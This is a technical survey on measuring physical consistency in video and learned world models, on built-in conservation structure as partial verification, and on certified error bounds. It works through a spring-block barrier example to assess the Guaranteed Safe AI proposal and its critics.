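Video adds the difficulty of measuring the motion in the first place. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, present CrashTwin, a test that uses collisions between two vehicles. Software tracks the vehicles in a generated video, estimates their distance from the camera, corrects for the camera's own motion and reconstructs their paths in three dimensions. The masses come from the simulator that produced the test scene or, for real scenes, from typical values for each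 type of vehicle. The momentum score is

J_p = |Σmᵢvᵢ⁺ − Σmᵢvᵢ⁻| / Σmᵢ|vᵢ⁻|

where vᵢ⁻ and vᵢ⁺ are the velocities of vehicle i just before and just after impact. A similar score covers angular momentum. The energy score is

J_E = max(0, (E⁺ − E⁻)/E⁻)

where E is the total kinetic energy. It penalises only increases, because a real crash turns kinetic energy into heat and bent metal.

The ideal value for all three scores is zero. Eight video generators scored between 0.68 and 0.96 on momentum and between 0.60 and 0.95 on energy. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have difficulty simulating the exchange of momentum and energy correctly, even when the vehicles look stable and move smoothly.

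The baseline for these scores is the reference crashes, which score 0.31 on momentum and 0.25 on energy. Much of this must be measurement error. In tests on simulated crashes, the reconstructed vehicle positions were wrong by 0.9 metres on average, even after correcting for overall scale. Outside forces may also contribute. A skidding car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared loses 1.75 metres per second in a quarter of a second, or about 13% of its speed if it started at 50 kilometres per hour.

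A bigger problem is that a video in which the vehicles never collide scores 1 on all three measures. The last column below shows what share of each generator's videos would have to lack a collision to produce its scores, if the rest were as good as the reference crashes.

| Source of video | Momentum | Angular momentum | Energy gain | Share without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference crashes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
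| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 47–56% |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 72–74% |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 93–94% |

For each generator, the three scores imply similar shares, so the averages may mostly reflect how often a generator produces a detectable collision. This doesn't prove that missing collisions explain the results, and Chen and colleagues show individual videos with clear violations, such as vehicles that nearly stop on impact and then speed up again. They also found that further training on crash videos improved one generator's momentum score from 0.89 to 0.65, but that could reflect more frequent detectable collisions. Reporting the share of videos with a collision separately from the scores for those collisions would show whether missing collisions explain these results.

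*WorldBench* (2026) makes a related criticism, that many earlier benchmarks give one coarse score to scenes involving several physical concepts. A low score therefore doesn't show which concept caused the failure. *PhyWorldBench* covers energy conservation among many other phenomena and relies partly on large-scale human evaluation. Human evaluators can spot an obviously impossible collision but can't measure a 10% gain in energy by eye.

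*RigidBench* supports the claim that visual quality is a poor guide to physical accuracy. It compares generated videos with simulated scenes whose three-dimensional trajectories are known exactly. Across seven models, motion accuracy had little correlation with visual quality, and the models that predicted motion best often had the worst visual scores.

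## Whether built-in structure counts as partial verification

A built-in constraint comes with a proof that covers every state, unlike a test on rollouts or generated video. This counts as partial verification if the term means proving that a component has one stated property on all inputs in a stated domain, without proving its other properties. Hamiltonian and equivariant networks both meet that definition, apart from rounding error.

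By itself, the proof establishes nothing about a real machine. It becomes useful for deciding whether the machine is safe when combined with a limit on the vector-field error δ, the largest gap between the learned and true rates of change in a stated region, and with evidence that no unknown force is adding energy.

### The case for

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a large model. Even a few billion weights are far more than verification tools can handle. A built-in constraint avoids this problem because the proof that it holds does not depend on the weights. For example, the proof that a Hamiltonian network keeps Ĥ constant is the same few lines whether the network has ten weights or ten billion.

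The proof also still holds after retraining, whereas a proof about one trained network stops applying as soon as a weight changes. All the force models that Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned kept their built-in symmetry, including the one whose simulation failed. The guarantee would end only if someone also changed the architecture, for instance by adding an output that predicts forces directly.

Built-in structure can also reduce the work of checking other properties. Suppose two bodies move in a plane and attract each other. Their state has eight numbers, so a program that divides the range of each number into 20 intervals has 25.6 billion boxes to check. If the real system and the model both behave the same way wherever the pair is and whichever way it faces, the program can fix the position of one body and the direction from it to the other. That leaves five numbers and 3.2 million boxes.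 Any error bound the program proves for those boxes also holds at every other position and orientation.

Hänseroth and Dreßler compare their approach with density-functional theory, the quantum-mechanical method behind much of the training data for force models. Density-functional theory relies on approximate formulas called functionals, which researchers judge partly by which exact mathematical constraints they satisfy. One functional, SCAN, satisfies all 17 constraints known to apply to functionals of its type. Hänseroth and Dreßler want researchers to judge force models in the same way, whether a model satisfies a constraint by construction or through training.

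### The case against

A property that holds for every setting of the weights already holds before training, so checking it gives no information about what the network has learned. A network with a constant Ĥ predicts that nothing ever moves, yet it has the same guarantee as a good simulator. Hänseroth and Dreßler likewise call a high score on their own tests necessary but not sufficient.

This is a good reason not to treat the proof as evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't make the proof worthless. Programmers accept the same limit when they use type checking, which can prove that a program never tries to multiply a number by text, but not that its answers are right.

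Built-in properties are more informative when we can define them without reference to the network, because we can then ask whether the real system has them. This is true of rotational symmetry, preservation of phase-space volume, and momentum conservation when the masses are known, but not of the constancy of Ĥ, which the network itself defines.

A more practical objection is that the assumption behind the structure may be false. When Gruver and colleagues added drag to their simulated pendulums, Hamiltonian networks without a term for outside forces fitted the data poorly. An ordinary network with second-order structure did about as well as a Hamiltonian network with that term and needed far fewer parameters.

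Weak friction is easier to miss than strong friction, which causes a poor fit. On the spring, a drag of γ = 0.001 changes the rate of change by at most 0.001 when the swing has radius 1, which noise in the data could easily hide. Yet after 1,000 units of time, or about 160 swings, the real swing has shrunk to 61% of its original size. A Hamiltonian network that fitted the spring perfectly in every other way would still predict a full swing. The proof that Ĥ is constant would still be correct, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a proof about the real block.

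### Fencing in a real block

The bounds derived earlier limit how much the true energy can change along the model's rollout. For a safety argument, the same reasoning can be used to limit how much the learned energy can change along the real system's trajectory.

Suppose the real system is Hamiltonian with an unknown energy H, the network is Hamiltonian with a known energy Ĥ, and δ limits the gap between their rates of change throughout a convex region of diameter D. H is constant along the real motion, so the earlier derivation works with H and Ĥ swapped, and gives

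|Ĥ(z(T)) − Ĥ(z(0))| ≤ δ·D

for as long as the real system stays in the region. Here z(T) is the state of the real system at time T, so nobody has to run the simulator.

The system never leaves the region if Ĥ is greater than Ĥ(z(0)) + δD everywhere on the region's edge. It cannot reach the edge, because the bound would still hold at the moment it arrived. The real motion therefore stays inside the contour, or level set, on which Ĥ equals Ĥ(z(0)) + δD.

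Suppose again that the engineer wants to prove that a block on a spring, starting at rest at q = 1, will never hit a barrier at q = 1.05. The network has learned Ĥ = (q² + p²)/2. The true energy may be slightly different, but δ is 0.01 throughout the disc of radius 1.05. The disc's diameter is 2.1, so δD is 0.021. The learned energy starts at 0.5 and can never exceed 0.521, but it is 0.551 on the edge of the disc. The real block therefore stays within 1.021 of q = 0 and never reaches the barrier. The argument works for any δ below about 0.024.

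This result depends heavily on knowing that both systems are Hamiltonian. If the engineer knew only that the two rates of change differ by at most 0.01, the difference could be a steady outward push that carries the block to the barrier in five units of time, less than one full swing.

### What an unmodelled force does

Now suppose that something also pushes the real block with a force of at most φ, which neither H nor Ĥ includes. This force changes H at a rate of at most φ times the block's speed. Within the disc, the speed is at most 1.06, which is the greatest speed the network predicts there plus δ. The limit on the learned energy becomes

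Ĥ(z(T)) ≤ Ĥ(z(0)) + δD + 1.06φT

and now rises with time. If φ is 0.001, a thousandth of the spring's greatest pull, the limit reaches 0.551 after 28 units of time. From then on, the engineer can no longer rule out a collision.

This bound is cautious, but a push of 0.001 that always acts in the direction of motion would still widen the swing by 0.004 per cycle, and the block would hit the barrier after about 12.5 cycles.

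| What the engineer knows about the real block | How long the barrier is provably out of reach |
|---|---|
| Its rate of change is within 0.01 of the network's | 5 units, less than one swing |
| It is also Hamiltonian | Forever |
| It is Hamiltonian apart from friction | Forever |
| It is Hamiltonian apart from an unknown force of up to 0.001 | 28 units, about 4.5 swings |

In the last two rows, δ covers only the gap between the two Hamiltonian parts.

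Friction doesn't weaken this proof, because it only removes energy and the barrier is dangerous only if the block has too much energy. Friction would undermine a proof that depends on the system keeping its energy. For example, a satellite in a low orbit slowly loses energy to the thin air around it, so a proof that assumed constant energy would lead to the wrong conclusion that the satellite stays in orbit forever.

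A small δ does not rule out outside forces. If the network's total error is at most 0.01, that error could easily include a steady push of 0.001. The engineer needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the block's energy over many swings.

### Certifying the vector-field error

The argument needs δ to hold at every state in the region. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, come closest to providing this. Their method works as follows:

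1. Divide the region into boxes.
2. In each box, replace the true rate of change with a linear approximation and a rigorous limit on the approximation's error.
3. Use a network verifier to search the box for any state where the network could differ from the true rate by more than a chosen ε. If there is none, the box is proved.
4. If the verifier finds such a state, compare the network with the true rate there. A real violation ends the search. If the violation came only from the approximation, divide the box and try again.

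This has been used on systems with up to seven dimensions. ε limits the error in each component separately, so for a state with n components, δ can be as large as √n times ε. With ε = 0.01, δ can reach 0.014 for the spring, which is small enough for the barrier proof, and 0.024 for a six-dimensional system.

The method needs linear upper and lower bounds on the true rate of change, but not an exact formula for it. If nobody knows the equations, the bounds have to come from measurements and an assumption about what happens between them. Suppose the measured error is never more than 0.005 and the engineer assumes the error varies by at most 1 per unit of distance. Proving δ = 0.01 on the disc then takes a grid of about 70,000 measurements. A six-dimensional cube of the same width would need more than 10¹⁶. The assumption could also be false, as it would be for the ripple in the chain of masses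 that Li and colleagues studied, where the force error varies 50 times as fast.

Hamiltonian networks are more complicated to certify because their predicted rates are derivatives of the network's output. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound such derivatives over a whole region by propagating linear upper and lower bounds through the chain rule, layer by layer, and dividing the region wherever the bounds are too loose. The same technique could certify δ for a Hamiltonian network.

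The method is designed to verify control barrier functions. A barrier function is positive inside a set of safe states and negative outside it. The verifier has to prove that, at every state on the edge of the set, some allowed control action stops the system from leaving. The method works on larger networks than earlier methods could handle, but it assumes the equations of motion are known.

The fence around the block would fail this check because the real motion may cross contours of Ĥ outwards at some points on the fence, which a barrier function doesn't allow. The fence still works because δD limits the total change in Ĥ and the block starts far enough inside.

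All these methods must bound a network's output over a range of inputs, and the simplest way can give very loose bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 4, but the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The excess compounds from layer to layer. In the paper's deepest test network, using such ranges for some of the layers loosened the final bounds by more than 700.

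A loose bound is correct but may be useless. If the true δ is 0.01 and the engineer can prove only a bound of 0.03, the barrier proof fails. Tighter methods track how each quantity depends on the original inputs, which takes more memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify processor memory as the main practical limit.

### Certificates for physics-informed networks

Another line of work certifies whole trajectories. A physics-informed neural network takes a time as input and outputs the state at that time. Training reduces its residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy a known differential equation. In *Certified machine learning*, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022) used the residual to derive a rigorous limit on the prediction error and applied it to two toy problems, one of them from control. Their second paper with the same main title extended this to equations for heat, waves and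 fluid flow.

Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, sharpen the limit for ordinary differential equations. If the residual is at most r and the starting state is exact, the error after a time T is at most

r(e^(μT) − 1)/μ

or rT when μ is zero. Here μ limits how fast nearby trajectories can move apart. Earlier versions used the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the rate of change varies from place to place, and this can be much larger. For the spring, neighbouring trajectories keep their distance, so μ is 0, while the Lipschitz constant is 1. With a residual of 0.001, the new limit after ten units of time is 0.01 and the old one is 22.

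The limit holds only while the exact and predicted trajectories both stay in a convex region where μ is valid, and it requires a bound on the residual at every moment. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a small residual at finitely many sampled points does not guarantee such a bound. Among equations in both space and time, it proves a fully computable bound on the distance to the exact solution only for one-dimensional reaction-diffusion equations.

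These certificates require the true equation, so they can show that a network solves an equation people already trust, but not that a learned simulator matches a system whose equations nobody knows. They could still certify the simulator's rollout against its own learned equations, which are known exactly.

### The region, rollouts and code

The engineer also has to prove that Ĥ is high enough everywhere on the edge of the region. For the spring, this takes one line of algebra. For a trained network, it is a standard problem for a verifier. It is easier than certifying δ because it involves the value of Ĥ, not its derivatives. For some systems no suitable region exists, as with a pendulum that has almost enough energy to go over the top.

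The barrier proof uses no rollout, so it needs no bound on integrator error. Answering a question about timing, such as whether two robot arms will be in the same place at the same time, would require a rollout and a bound on that error.

Finally, the program has to implement the architecture correctly. For the block on its spring, ordinary rounding in a small network might add a millionth to δ, which hardly matters when the proof still holds if δ rises from 0.01 to 0.024. Hatfield-Dodds warns that a proof is irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, which is too strong for this example. But someone has to establish that the rounding error is that small, and a programming mistake could cause an error of any size.

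Software verification can help with such mistakes. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would still leave a failure rate of about 40%. Dickson uses the example to argue against expecting strong guarantees about the physical world, but it also shows that engineers find partial verification useful.

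### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks of a world model

Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, requires proofs of safety relative to a world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, explains that the world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, even though it gives no exact value.

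A Hamiltonian network is not sound in this sense, because it predicts a single trajectory, which is almost certainly a little wrong. Mathiesen and colleagues make a network sound by adding an unknown disturbance no larger than the certified error δ, so that the model includes every trajectory of the true system. If the real system is Hamiltonian, the engineer can also require the disturbance to be Hamiltonian. This excludes the steady outward push and makes the model precise enough to prove that the block will never reach the barrier.

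Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The objection applies to the block, where the proof replaces the claim that the block never hits the barrier with claims about δ and outside forces. But these claims are easier to test, because an engineer can measure the block's energy after every swing without waiting for a collision.

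Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to cover only rough approximations over short periods, at best. The table above largely supports this, because even a tiny unknown force shortens the guarantee from forever to 28 units of time. A short guarantee can still be useful if someone keeps renewing it. According to the reply, operators can run a system for a limited time and shut it down unless they can verify it again. If the block's learned energy is still at or below 0.5 after 20 units, the 28-unit guarantee starts again.

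The barrier proof needs only an upper limit on the starting energy, although Dickson also argues that such proofs need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. If the engineer knows the block's position and momentum to within 0.01 each, the learned energy starts at no more than 0.510 and can't exceed 0.531, which is below the 0.551 at the edge.

His objection is much stronger for the threats that worry him most, such as a harmful virus. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. No known energy function would constrain an infection.

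The starting state can also be hard to obtain if it comes from a camera. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the view among dependability engineers that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine-learned perception. If that is right, a proof that starts from such a model is only as reliable as the perception that built it.

Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and operating limits behind a safety claim often lie outside the world model. Here too, Ĥ does not record the size of δ, the radius of the disc or the absence of outside forces.

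One way to deal with this is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. The reply's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which used three extra springs to approximate the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently and switch to a backup controller.

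For the block, the monitor can calculate Ĥ from the measured state and raise an alarm if Ĥ exceeds 0.521. With the push of 0.001 and an accurate Ĥ, the alarm goes off after about five swings, seven swings before the collision. Whatever pushes the block, its learned energy has to pass through 0.521 before it reaches 0.551, but a sudden blow could leave no time to react.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says it is laughable to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The block is a very simple counterexample to both claims. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the physical world, and monitoring is how the engineer finds out if one has failed.

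### Identity tests as attempts at refutation

One clear violation in an identity test refutes the claim that a model obeys a physical rule everywhere, but no number of passes proves it. If a fault affects one state in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. A complete network verifier also looks for violations, but it covers the whole region, so finding none proves the rule holds there.

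When the architecture already guarantees a property, testing for it checks the code. Hänseroth and Dreßler found an example in M3GNet, a force model. Each atom's energy depends only on its surroundings, so the predictions for a crystal shouldn't depend on which repeating cell describes it, but M3GNet scored only 0.29 out of 1 on this test. They suspect that the program mishandles the lists of neighbouring atoms when the cell is skewed, a mistake that a proof about the architecture could not have revealed.

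For a property the model has only learned, tests are usually the main evidence, and it helps to aim them at states where a violation is most likely or would do the most damage. But identity tests cannot supply the δ that the barrier proof needs, because they compare a model's outputs with one another, while δ measures the gap between the model and the real system.
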